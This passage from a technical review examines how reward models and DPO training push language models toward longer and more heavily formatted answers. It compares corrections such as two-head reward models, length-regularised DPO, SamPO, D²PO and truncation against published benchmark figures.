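This comparison does not show how much of the extra formatting the injected bias caused, because it includes no three-round run with the baseline reward model. Dong and colleagues trained a model from the same starting point with FsfairX, a reward model with no deliberately injected bias, and the trained model's use of bold text rose from 0.4% to 41.5%. This suggests that ordinary bias can be enough to produce extra formatting. FsfairX has a stronger preference for bold text than the injected reward model (95.5% against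 83%) and a weaker one for lists (68.5% against 80%). The model trained with FsfairX likewise uses more bold text and fewer lists than the one trained with the injected reward model, though the two experiments also used different group sizes and reference models.

Win rates may also have risen partly because the judge prefers formatted responses, a bias that the length correction does not remove. Over the three rounds, the length-controlled win rate more than tripled, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose only from 76.9% to 80.5%. This does not show how much of the gain came from format, because mathematics is a narrow test and DPO may have improved other abilities more.

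### Separating format from quality

To correct the scores, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, had developed for length. The reward model has two output layers, called heads, which give each answer two scores. One, r^A, is meant to measure quality and the other, r^D, to absorb the effect of format. Both heads learn from the preference labels, which the model predicts from the sum of the two scores:

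$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r^A(x,y_w) + r^D(x,y_w) - r^A(x,y_l) - r^D(x,y_l)\big)$$

A second loss separates their roles. Let k be the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and ρ the correlation over a batch of training examples. The second loss is

$$L_C = \left|\rho(r^A, k)\right| - \rho(r^D, k)$$

This loss is lowest when the amount of formatting has no correlation with the quality score and a correlation of 1 with the format score. Training computes the loss separately for the chosen and rejected answers, multiplies it by a constant λ, and adds it to the first loss.

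To score new answers, the developer should keep r^A and discard r^D. Zhang and colleagues write that they use only r^D, but this appears to be a slip. The second loss trains r^D to rise with formatting, so a reward model that used only r^D would score little except format. It would prefer the formatted version of nearly every test pair, whereas their corrected model prefers it only about half the time. *ODIN* also keeps the quality head and discards the length head.

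The table shows the preference for each format and the accuracy on four parts of RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues first removed the RewardBench comparisons in which only one answer had the relevant formatting. All two-head results use λ = 0.2.

| Correction | Bold text | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
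| Two heads, bold only | 53.5% | – | 81.5% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 77.6% |
| Two heads, bold only, reordered data | 52.5% | – | 97.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| Two heads, bold and lists, reordered data | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Delete formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

The first two-head version nearly removed the preference for bold text, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell by about 17 points. Halving λ recovered less than three points. The problem was that bold text is rare in the training data. If 1% of answers contain it, a batch of 128 will include about one such answer on average, and more than a quarter of batches will include none. The correlation then depends on one or two answers, or cannot be computed.

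Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs by whether they contained the pattern and skipped the second loss for batches without it. This restored nearly all of the accuracy while keeping the preference close to 50%. Lists are much more common, and correcting for them without sorting caused a smaller drop in chat accuracy, to 92.7%.

Deleting every pair that contained a formatted answer also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy fell on all four parts of RewardBench. Accuracy may have fallen because the dataset was smaller or because deletion changed the mix of prompts, since some kinds of question get answers with lists more often than others. Deleting a random 57% of pairs would have helped separate these effects, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

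The experiment used the corrected reward model to rank existing language models rather than to train a new one. Llama models fell in the ranking, while Claude and GPT-4 models rose. The results therefore show that two heads can remove a format preference from the scores, but they do not show how much less formatting a model trained on those scores would use.

Researchers have since developed other corrections. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses the same proportions of injected data and also brings both preferences close to 50%. Its figures for the uncorrected model, 89.0% and 92.5%, are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so they should not count as an independent replication of the bias. *SteerRM* (2026) corrects the reward model without changing the training data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal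 activity into separate features, to find those that respond to formatting marks. These features appear in the early layers and transfer well between reward models, so a developer can reuse one set to correct several models.

### Newer tests of style bias

Length and formatting biases may do little harm when two answers are equally good, but they matter more when they lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both correct and incorrect, and then rewrote each in plainer styles, so every answer has three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting.

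Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy is the reward model's accuracy on the three where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy is its accuracy on the three where the styles match, and hard accuracy is its accuracy on the three where the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three measures.

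FsfairX scored 86.5% on easy comparisons, 71.3% on normal ones and 43.3% on hard ones, where the incorrect answer was more elaborate. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average of the nearly 40 models tested, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%. Both did worse than random guessing on the hard comparisons. One DPO-trained model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it favoured plainer answers.

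Hard accuracy reflects both length and format. In the chat questions, correct answers average 40 tokens in the short version, 351 in the detailed plain version and 423 in the Markdown version. Two of the three hard comparisons pair a short correct answer with a much longer incorrect one, so length probably explains much of the drop.

Liu and colleagues also looked at language models trained by PPO with four different reward models. Those whose reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat lost less of their score when a benchmark adjusted for style. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only four models, but it fits the results of Zhang and colleagues.

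Scores on RM-Bench have since improved. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a new dataset of more than 40,000 human-labelled examples and reached an average of 82.4%, up from Skywork's 70.1%. The average includes all three kinds of comparison, so it does not by itself show how much the style bias has fallen.

Another recent benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), tests quality more thoroughly but does not isolate format. It uses new human-written prompts, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it on average than on the original RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists the benchmark's six parts as factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. A reward model could do well on all six and still, whenever two answers are otherwise equal, score the one with bold text higher.

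### Whether readers want the formatting

The 50% target is right only if formatting has no value, but readers may find a list easier to follow than a paragraph. The test pairs also started from answers that a model had written with a list or bold text. Many of the prompts probably suited that format, so removing it may have made the answers worse.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with human judgments instead of a fixed 50%. They had a language model rewrite answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions as lists, then rewrite the results without lists, so that the model had rewritten both versions. Three people judged each pair. The preference models they tested chose the list version 89.5% of the time. The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and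 for vague answers. People preferred the list versions about as often as the reward models did.

That is good evidence that a preference for lists is not always a mistake. But it comes from a small set of short English questions, and the instructions asked participants to pay close attention to formatting as well as content. Without that instruction, they might have cared less about formatting. When only one of two answers in the reward models' training data had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, but those answers also differed in other ways.

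Chatbot Arena votes also show that style affects human preference. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that model rankings changed after a correction for length and Markdown, and treats presentation as a real part of what people prefer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from Arena votes in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. Because these cases were selected, they do not show how often this happens, but they do show that a reward model which almost always favours formatting will mispredict what some readers prefer.

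Training on a preference for formatting can cause problems even when readers share that preference. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model can add formatting more easily than it can improve its content, so training is likely to increase formatting first. They also give two examples in which GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, then reversed the ranking once A had bold text or a list. In one, both answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow and B was slightly more rigorous, but bold text alone moved A ahead. Readers might accept slightly less rigor in exchange for bold text in a shadow calculation, but they probably wouldn't accept the factual errors in RM-Bench.

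Overcorrecting for a bias can also increase disagreement with human judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always the rejected one. Disagreement with human judges fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models had already preferred lists about as often as people did.

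## Why DPO answers grow longer than the answers it was trained on

In the cases so far, a reward model scored the answers, and best-versus-worst selection widened the length gap. Verbosity drift can occur without either. Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human-labelled pairs in which the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The trained model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Since neither a reward model nor best-versus-worst selection was involved, the extra length must have come from the labels, the loss or both.

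### From a gap of three tokens to answers twice as long

Park and colleagues used two public datasets, one of paired replies from conversations with an Anthropic assistant and the other of paired summaries of Reddit posts.

| | Anthropic dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Average chosen answer (tokens) | 79.6 | 37.9 |
| Average rejected answer (tokens) | 75.7 | 35.2 |
| Average length gap (tokens) | 3.9 | 2.7 |
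| Standard deviation of chosen answers (tokens) | 74.0 | 13.9 |

After fine-tuning, they ran DPO with β set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers to held-out prompts from each model. Lower values of β, which let the policy move further from the reference model, gave longer answers. Many of these were well outside the range of lengths in the data.

On the dialogues, with β at 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. Further training made the answers longer without improving the win rate.

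The formula from Pan and colleagues, with its exponent of 1/β, shows how such a small gap can have such a large effect. Suppose that the lengths of chosen, rejected and reference answers to a prompt all follow bell curves of the same width, and that the answers differ only in length. If the chosen answers average m_w tokens and the rejected ones m_l, the optimal policy's answers are longer than the reference model's by

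$$\frac{m_w - m_l}{\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the 2.7-token gap on the Reddit summaries becomes an increase of 27 tokens, and the 3.9-token gap on the dialogues becomes an increase of 39. With β at 0.05, the increases are 54 and 78 tokens, enough to double the length of a dialogue answer and more than double that of a summary. A model trained with this loss could therefore fit the labels perfectly and still write answers far longer than the training answers.

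The formula can't reliably predict how much longer answers will get, because real lengths are skewed and training stops short of the optimum. For reward-scored pairs with a gap of 270 characters, as in the earlier example for groups of eight, it predicts an increase of 2,700 characters, many times what DPO usually produces. But it does explain why a lower β leads to longer answers, and why a small length gap in the data can still have a large effect.

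### Length and the implicit reward

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward, which shows what a DPO-trained model has learned to prefer. They computed this reward for the answers in the dataset and for new answers from the trained model, then measured how well length predicted it. Length explained almost none of the variance in reward for the dataset answers, but 30% to 46% for the model's own answers. They conclude that the model learns a preference for length that hardly shows in the dataset answers but, through extrapolation, has a strong effect on answers unlike them.

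The bell-curve calculation gives a similar result. At its optimum, each extra token raises the implicit reward by the length gap divided by the variance of length, or about 0.015 points on the Reddit summaries. A summary one standard deviation longer than average gains only 0.2 points, which other differences between answers can easily hide, while one 40 tokens longer than average gains 0.6.

However, part of the correlation on the model's own answers would appear in any model that training had changed, even one with no preference for length. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens. On answers the policy writes, the expected log ratio between policy and reference at each position can't be negative, because it is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The sum therefore tends to grow as the answer continues. This isn't necessarily true of answers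 from elsewhere, including the dataset. The figure of 30% to 46% therefore probably overstates how much the model had learned to value length.

This built-in effect is only part of the explanation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) repeated the measurement in a follow-up study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using Reddit summaries and Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained more of the variance in reward in the smallest model, and in models that had stayed close to the reference. The built-in effect should be weakest close to the reference, so something else must contribute there. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference. Length can explain much of the variance in reward even when the answers are fairly short, so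 this result doesn't mean that models kept close to the reference write the longest answers.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses DPO to teach a model new facts, reports a more extreme form of the problem. Some of the trained model's outputs gave the answer near the start, then repeated an explanatory sentence until they reached the length limit. Excluding the end-of-sequence token (which marks where an answer stops) from the loss made such outputs less common but did not eliminate them.

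### Putting a price on length

Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge the policy a fixed price α for every token. The policy now has to maximise the reward minus α times the answer's length, |y|, while staying close to the reference model as before. The derivation then follows that of ordinary DPO, with r(x,y) − α|y| in place of r(x,y). Solving for the reward in terms of the ideal policy π* gives

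$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha |y|$$

Z(x) cancels as before, and the length-regularised loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big) \right)$$

The length term has a plus sign because the expression inside σ models the rater's preference for the chosen answer. If that answer is longer, the length term is positive and already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less left to learn from the pair. If the chosen answer is shorter, the rater preferred it despite its length, and the policy has more to learn.

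The effect shows in the weight each pair receives. At the first step both implicit rewards are zero, so the weight (again leaving out β) is σ(−α × length gap). With α at 0.01 per token, a pair gets a weight of σ(−1), or 0.27, if its chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and σ(1), or 0.73, if it is 100 tokens shorter. Plain DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5.

In the running example, at roughly four characters per token, E is about 375 tokens longer than A. The pair E over A would start with a weight of 0.02, so the model would at first learn almost nothing from it. The pair B over A, with a gap of about 75 tokens, would start at 0.32. The loss therefore partly compensates for a poor choice of pair, but it can't recover B if the developer has already discarded it.

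Even if longer and shorter answers won equally often and by the same margins, leaving no length bias to cancel, the term would still give more weight to pairs with shorter chosen answers, and training would push the model towards brevity. The developer therefore has to decide how much to value brevity.

With the length term, answers were on average only slightly longer than the fine-tuned model's. Win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was significant. The gain is clearer between models whose answers are equally long. Raising β to 0.5 also shortens answers, but it limits every change from the fine-tuned model, not just length. Regularised models with a lower β matched the average length of the plain β = 0.5 models and had win rates close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries. In a two-pass run on the dialogues,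 the regularised model kept improving after plain DPO had peaked, and finished with a higher win rate and answers little more than half as long.

Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess α, because Park and colleagues give conflicting values. For the summaries, they give 0.05 in one experiment, 0.2 and 0.5 in another, and 0.02 and 0.05 in an appendix. For the dialogues, they mostly give 0.005 or 0.01, but 0.1 for the run of two passes and 0.05 for the sample answers. On the summaries, a pair whose chosen answer is 10 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of 0.38 if α is 0.05 and 0.007 if it is 0.5. The larger value would nearly remove many ordinary pairs from training, so 0.2 and 0.5 are probably misprints for 0.02 and 0.05.

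In a small test closer to reward-scored pairs, Park and colleagues also trained Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 on GPT-scored answers from UltraFeedback, pairing the best of four answers with a random one of the other three. The average answer length was 252 before DPO, 276 after plain DPO and 269 with α at 0.05. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, were almost identical at 6.48 and 6.50. The length term removed less than a third of the growth, even though a 100-token gap at that α would shift the initial weight from 0.5 to below 0.01.

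Later comparisons are less favourable to the length term. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the best-tuned versions of many losses in four settings. The length-controlled win rates of the regularised loss and plain DPO were within half a point of each other in three settings, and the regularised loss led by 2.7 points in the fourth. The paper does not report answer lengths, so the regularised models' answers may have been shorter at the same quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the length term did not stop win rates from falling once the policy had moved too far from the reference. They also found that the regularised model did worse than plain DPO when the policy was close to the reference.

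A developer could also learn the size of the length penalty from the data. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a term of the same form to the loss and fits its coefficient along with the policy. For length, the term applies only when one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. On MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments, the method removed about half of the length increase from DPO without lowering judged quality, in models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Some of the remaining increase may come from pairs below the 1.5 threshold, where the term is zero.

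They also prove that the labels alone can't determine the right reward for length. If every annotator favours long answers equally, the judgments look the same whether long answers are better or the annotators all share a bias. Adding a constant to the shared bias and subtracting it from the reward for length leaves the probability of every judgment unchanged. Their method either starts from the reference model and keeps its behaviour as the default, or has the developer state a target. In Park and colleagues' loss, the developer makes the same kind of choice by setting α.

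### Longer answers add more terms to the loss

The labels may not be the only source of the extra length. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the DPO loss itself depends on length. A language model assigns a probability to each token given those before it, so the log ratio for an answer of T tokens is a sum of T terms:

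$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is everything before it. A longer answer has more terms, so the same small change per token adds up to a larger implicit reward.

In the example group, E has about 650 tokens and A about 275. If training has raised the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01 and β is 0.1, E's implicit reward is 0.65 and A's is 0.275. E's reward is 0.375 higher, although the model has learned nothing that separates the two answers. Lu and colleagues say that DPO overestimates the reward in pairs where the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it where the chosen answer is shorter. In their account, the overestimated pairs then contribute more to training and make the model verbose.

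That last step leaves out the pair's weight in the DPO gradient, which falls as the chosen answer's lead grows, in this example from 0.5 to 0.41. The longer answer still has more tokens for the gradient to act on, so the two effects oppose each other. The lead can also turn negative, because DPO often lowers the probability of both answers. If every token had lost 0.01 instead, E would trail by 0.375 points and the weight would rise to 0.59.

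*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a measurement that fits this second case. In 1,000 random pairs during DPO training, the loss was higher when the chosen answer was longer and lower when it was shorter. Overestimation predicts the opposite, but the result is the same, because pairs with a higher loss get more weight and so push the model harder towards long answers. The sum over tokens can therefore favour length in more than one way. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also argues that DPO is sensitive to length, and reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter with a modified loss.

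Lu and colleagues' correction, SamPO, computes the log ratios on the same number of tokens from each answer. It uses every token of the shorter answer and draws an equal number at random from the longer one. For E over A, it would use all 275 of A's tokens and a random 275 of E's. In the example where every token had gained 0.01, E's false lead would disappear.

To test the idea, they trained Tulu-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. With plain DPO, the average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 after training on the longer-chosen pairs and 40.6 after training on the shorter-chosen pairs. With SamPO, the scores were 50.8 and 49.7. A model trained only on pairs where the shorter answer wins may reasonably learn to write very little, so the drop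 under plain DPO does not by itself prove a fault in the loss. But SamPO avoided most of the drop with the same pairs and labels, so the number of tokens in the sum mattered.

The next table gives lengths in tokens and length-controlled win rates for models trained on UltraFeedback. The length-regularised row comes from Lu and colleagues' own run of Park and colleagues' method.

| Training | Tulu-2-13B: length | Tulu-2-13B: win rate | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: length | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: win rate |
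|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 10.0% | 421 | 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% |
| Length-regularised DPO | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% |

On Tulu, the length-regularised loss removed all of the growth in answer length that DPO caused, but lost some of the improvement in win rate. SamPO removed only 30% of the growth and had the highest win rate. Plain DPO did not lengthen Llama's answers, so growth depends on the starting model as well as on the pairs and the loss. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama's answers did not grow because the model had already been through extensive preference training.

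Lu and colleagues also tested SamPO on Pythia 2.8B with the two datasets that Park and colleagues had used. On the dialogues, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens against 250 for DPO, and beat the fine-tuned model more often (83% against 74%). On the summaries, SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. The length-regularised loss barely shortened the dialogue answers, to 246 tokens, whereas Park and colleagues had found a large reduction. A different α could explain the disagreement, as could a copying error, because another method in the same table has exactly the same average length, 246.28 tokens.

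Averaging the log ratios is simpler than sampling them. Lu and colleagues tried this on Tulu, rescaling the average by the mean length of the two answers, and got shorter answers (283 tokens) but a lower win rate (14.5%) than with SamPO. Some developers now use an average anyway. *Limite 1B* (2026), for example, divides each log ratio by the answer's length.

### Giving later tokens less weight or none

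SamPO treats tokens at the start and end of an answer alike, but the start may matter more. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the beginnings of answers in preference datasets. On one Skywork dataset, a reward model trained on the first 40% of each answer was right on 76.4% of RewardBench comparisons, compared with 75.9% for one trained on full answers. With only the first 25%, accuracy fell to 69.9%.

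Shao and colleagues' method, D²PO, multiplies the log ratio at position t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.98, the weight halves about every 34 tokens and is below 0.02 by token 200. The weights add up to 49.8 over A's 275 tokens and to 50 over a very long answer, so E's extra 375 tokens add almost nothing to the sum.

Shao and colleagues tested the method on best-versus-worst pairs. Each model wrote five answers per prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. The table shows average answer lengths in characters on AlpacaEval 2, with length-controlled win rates in brackets.

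| Model | Before training | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D²PO, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,971 (40.1%) | 1,971 (47.6%) | 1,937 (49.9%) | 1,705 (53.5%) |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1,566 (47.2%) | 1,737 (53.4%) | 1,948 (57.1%) | 1,950 (59.7%) |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 1,879 (47.7%) | 2,081 (53.3%) | 2,160 (57.3%) | 1,853 (62.1%) |

D²PO had the highest win rate on all three models. Its answers were shorter than DPO's on Llama and Mistral, but on Gemma they were 213 characters longer than DPO's at the same β. Part of the improvement may come from D²PO's unusual choice to start the discount at the beginning of the prompt. After a prompt of 100 tokens, even the first token of the answer has a weight of only 0.13. This acts much like a lower β, and lowering β to 0.01 also raises DPO's win rate in the table. D²PO still beat that version of DPO by 2.7 to 4.8 points.

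The reduction in length also depends on the pairs. When Shao and colleagues trained on the original UltraFeedback answers, which other models had written, D²PO's answers were longer than DPO's on Llama and Gemma and slightly shorter on Mistral. Discounting the later tokens removes most of their direct influence, but if the chosen answers begin in a way that sets up a long and detailed response, the model can still learn to begin that way.

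The simplest remedy is to cut the longer answer to the length of the shorter one before training. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, call this POET. The original label must still be right after the cut, so they had a model complete the shortened answers and scored the results with ArmoRM. The ranking stayed the same in 91% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Where the ranking held in only 93.8% of pairs, the method lowered the win rate of SimPO, a related training loss. They warn against using POET for mathematics, where the decisive part may be the last line.

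They also compared three of the corrections on one model, Mistral-7B, after supervised fine-tuning and training on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 931 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| DPO | 1,569 | 12.9% | 10.6% |
| SamPO | 1,319 | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| D²PO | 1,925 | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Equal-length truncation | 1,401 | 24.7% | 17.7% |

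Truncation nearly doubled DPO's length-controlled win rate, and a further test suggests that equal length was the main reason. Cutting each answer to half its own length, so a chosen answer that was longer stayed longer, raised the rate only from 12.9% to 17.2%. Cutting both answers to the same length and then halving them gave 24.9%. Truncation helped less with models that were already strong. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it shortened answers from 1,998 characters to 1,615 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

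### Why one explanation is not enough

Unequal numbers of tokens in the sum are only part of the cause, since equalising them reduces the growth but does not stop it. On Mistral-7B, DPO added 638 characters to the average answer. SamPO removed 39% of that increase and truncation removed 26%. Even when trained on pairs of equal length, the model wrote answers about 50% longer than it had before training.

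Truncation may leave some information about length in the pairs. The shorter answer stays complete, so if training includes its end-of-sequence token, the loss still reflects where that answer stops. When the shorter answer is the rejected one, as it is somewhat more often, training makes stopping at that point less likely. The opening of an answer can also signal its length, since an introduction to ten tips leads to a longer answer than an introduction to three. Neither correction removes these signals, and a model that has learned to prefer signs of a longer answer will write longer answers, much as Park and colleagues' account predicts.

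A preference learned from the labels can't be the whole explanation either, because SamPO and truncation shorten most models' answers without changing any labels. Training on fewer tokens may explain some of this, since it changes how strongly each pair affects the model. But it would not easily explain why SamPO prevented most of the collapse on UltraFeedback pairs with shorter chosen answers.

The effects of the two causes therefore seem to add together, and they are hard to separate because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. The shares above come from one model and can't be applied to others, especially as plain DPO did not lengthen Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers in two of the experiments. The success of the length-regularised loss on Tulu doesn't show which cause was larger either, because a penalty on every token counteracts growth from any source.

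The length-regularised loss is the only one of these methods with a setting, α, that directly controls the length penalty, but α needs tuning, and setting it too high can reduce quality. SamPO and truncation often improve win rates but don't remove all of the growth in length. None of these methods deals directly with format. Ferrara and colleagues warn that correcting one attribute can leave another bias untouched or replace one shortcut with another, so a model that can no longer gain by writing more might still gain by using more bold text.

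## Storm-7B: three rounds of training with and without a length term

One round of DPO may lengthen a model's answers only slightly, but repeated rounds can lengthen them a lot. Jie Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this while developing Storm-7B, which they trained for three rounds with a length term in the loss. For comparison, they also ran iterative DPO without that term.

The first round used ranked answers from an existing dataset. In the second and third, the latest model wrote new answers, the reward model Starling-RM-34B ranked them, and training continued from that latest model. In the reward model's documentation, *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues warn that the reward model probably favours longer answers and certain formats. They trained it on rankings by GPT-4 and expect it to reproduce GPT-4's preferences. The judge in AlpacaEval 2 is also a version of GPT-4, so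 the benchmark is likely to reward some of the biases that the reward model puts into the pairs.

| Model | Average answer (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | – | – |
| Plain iterative DPO, round three | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| With the length term, round three | about 2,000 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

Plain training, without the length term, made answers about four times as long. The plain model leads by 7.3 points on the raw win rate, but the model trained with the length term leads by 5 points once the benchmark corrects for length. One sentence in the paper gives the plain model's length-controlled rate as 12%, but that figure should be read as the gap of about 12 points between its raw and length-controlled rates.

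The 45.5% is less certain than the 50.5%. The benchmark's baseline answers average 364 words, or roughly 2,000 characters, according to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024). Training with the length term produced answers about as long as the baseline's, so the correction changed almost nothing. Without the term, answers were more than two and a half times as long, so probably few of the 805 comparisons involved answers of similar length, and the 45.5% depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

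### Why each round adds to the last

Best-versus-worst selection compares answers only within a group, so whether an answer counts as long depends on what the current model writes. Suppose one round of training makes all five answers in the example group 30% longer without changing the order of their scores. The average length rises from 1,780 to 2,314 characters, so an answer of 2,100 characters, like the original D, is now shorter than average instead of longer. Best-versus-worst selection still picks E over A, but E now has 3,380 characters and A has 1,430, so the length gap has grown from 1,500 to 1,950.

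The choice of reference model also affects length. At the optimum in the earlier bell-curve calculation, the average length differs from the reference model's by the length gap divided by β. If every round uses the original model as its reference, the optimum stays at the same distance from that model unless the gap widens, but if each round uses the previous round's model, the shifts add up. When longer answers also vary more in length, each shift is larger than the last and the growth compounds. Answers from Storm's plain version grew longer by an average of 60% per round.

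In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that most of the growth in length can come after the first round. They gave a Mistral-7B model an initial round of DPO on human preference data, then ran four rounds on its own answers, with 5,000 new prompts in each. The model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a reward model, PairRM, picked the better one. The average answer was 1,409 characters long at the start, 1,418 after one round and 1,709 after four.

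Answers grew much faster with SPA, a method that ranks the pairs by the policy's own implicit reward instead of an outside reward model. They reached 2,412 characters after four rounds from the same starting point. SPA's ranking changes with the policy, so a preference for length learned in one round can influence the labels in the next. But the two runs also used different values of β, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole difference.

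Continuing from the latest model seems to be important. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, trained a small Qwen model to show traits such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated cycles of DPO that preferred the latest model's answers to the initial model's. The traits often grew stronger when each cycle continued from the latest model, and in some runs they became extreme. They mostly did not grow stronger when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the growth there stopped after the second cycle.

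Restarting also restored the original reference model, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the reference. Roe and colleagues used no reward model and did not study length, so their result supports the explanation for Storm-7B only by analogy.

Changing only the reference model can also affect quality. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the length-controlled win rate of plain iterative DPO against GPT-4.1-nano peaked at 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third, so more rounds are not always better, even after correcting for length. Using an average of the earlier models as the reference gave 31.6% in the third round, and using a weighted average with learned weights gave 38.8%.

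### How the length term limits growth

From the second round on, Jie Liu and colleagues used the length term that Park and colleagues derived, with α set to 0.02. If α applies per token, this is twice the value in the earlier worked example. The pair E over A would then start with a weight of about 0.0006 instead of 0.02, so it would have almost no effect on training at first.

The bell-curve calculation also suggests why a fixed α can limit growth over several rounds. With the length term, the shift in average length at the optimum becomes

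$$\frac{(m_w - m_l) - \alpha s^2}{\beta}$$

where m_w and m_l are the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and s is the standard deviation of length, all in tokens. If the correlation between score and length stays the same, the length gap grows in proportion to s, while the penalty grows with its square. As answers become longer and more varied, the penalty catches up with the gap, and growth stops when the two are equal. With α at 0.02 and a standard deviation of 60 tokens, that happens at a gap of 72 tokens. Beyond that point, the term shortens answers. As before, the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

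In Storm-7B, the length term removed about 85% of the growth in length. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a coefficient of 0.01 removed only about a third, with answers after four rounds averaging 1,613 characters instead of 1,709. In a one-round test with a coefficient of 0.1, answers averaged 1,519 characters, 101 more than without the term. That may be noise from a single run, but it means a developer can't assume that a higher coefficient will give shorter answers.

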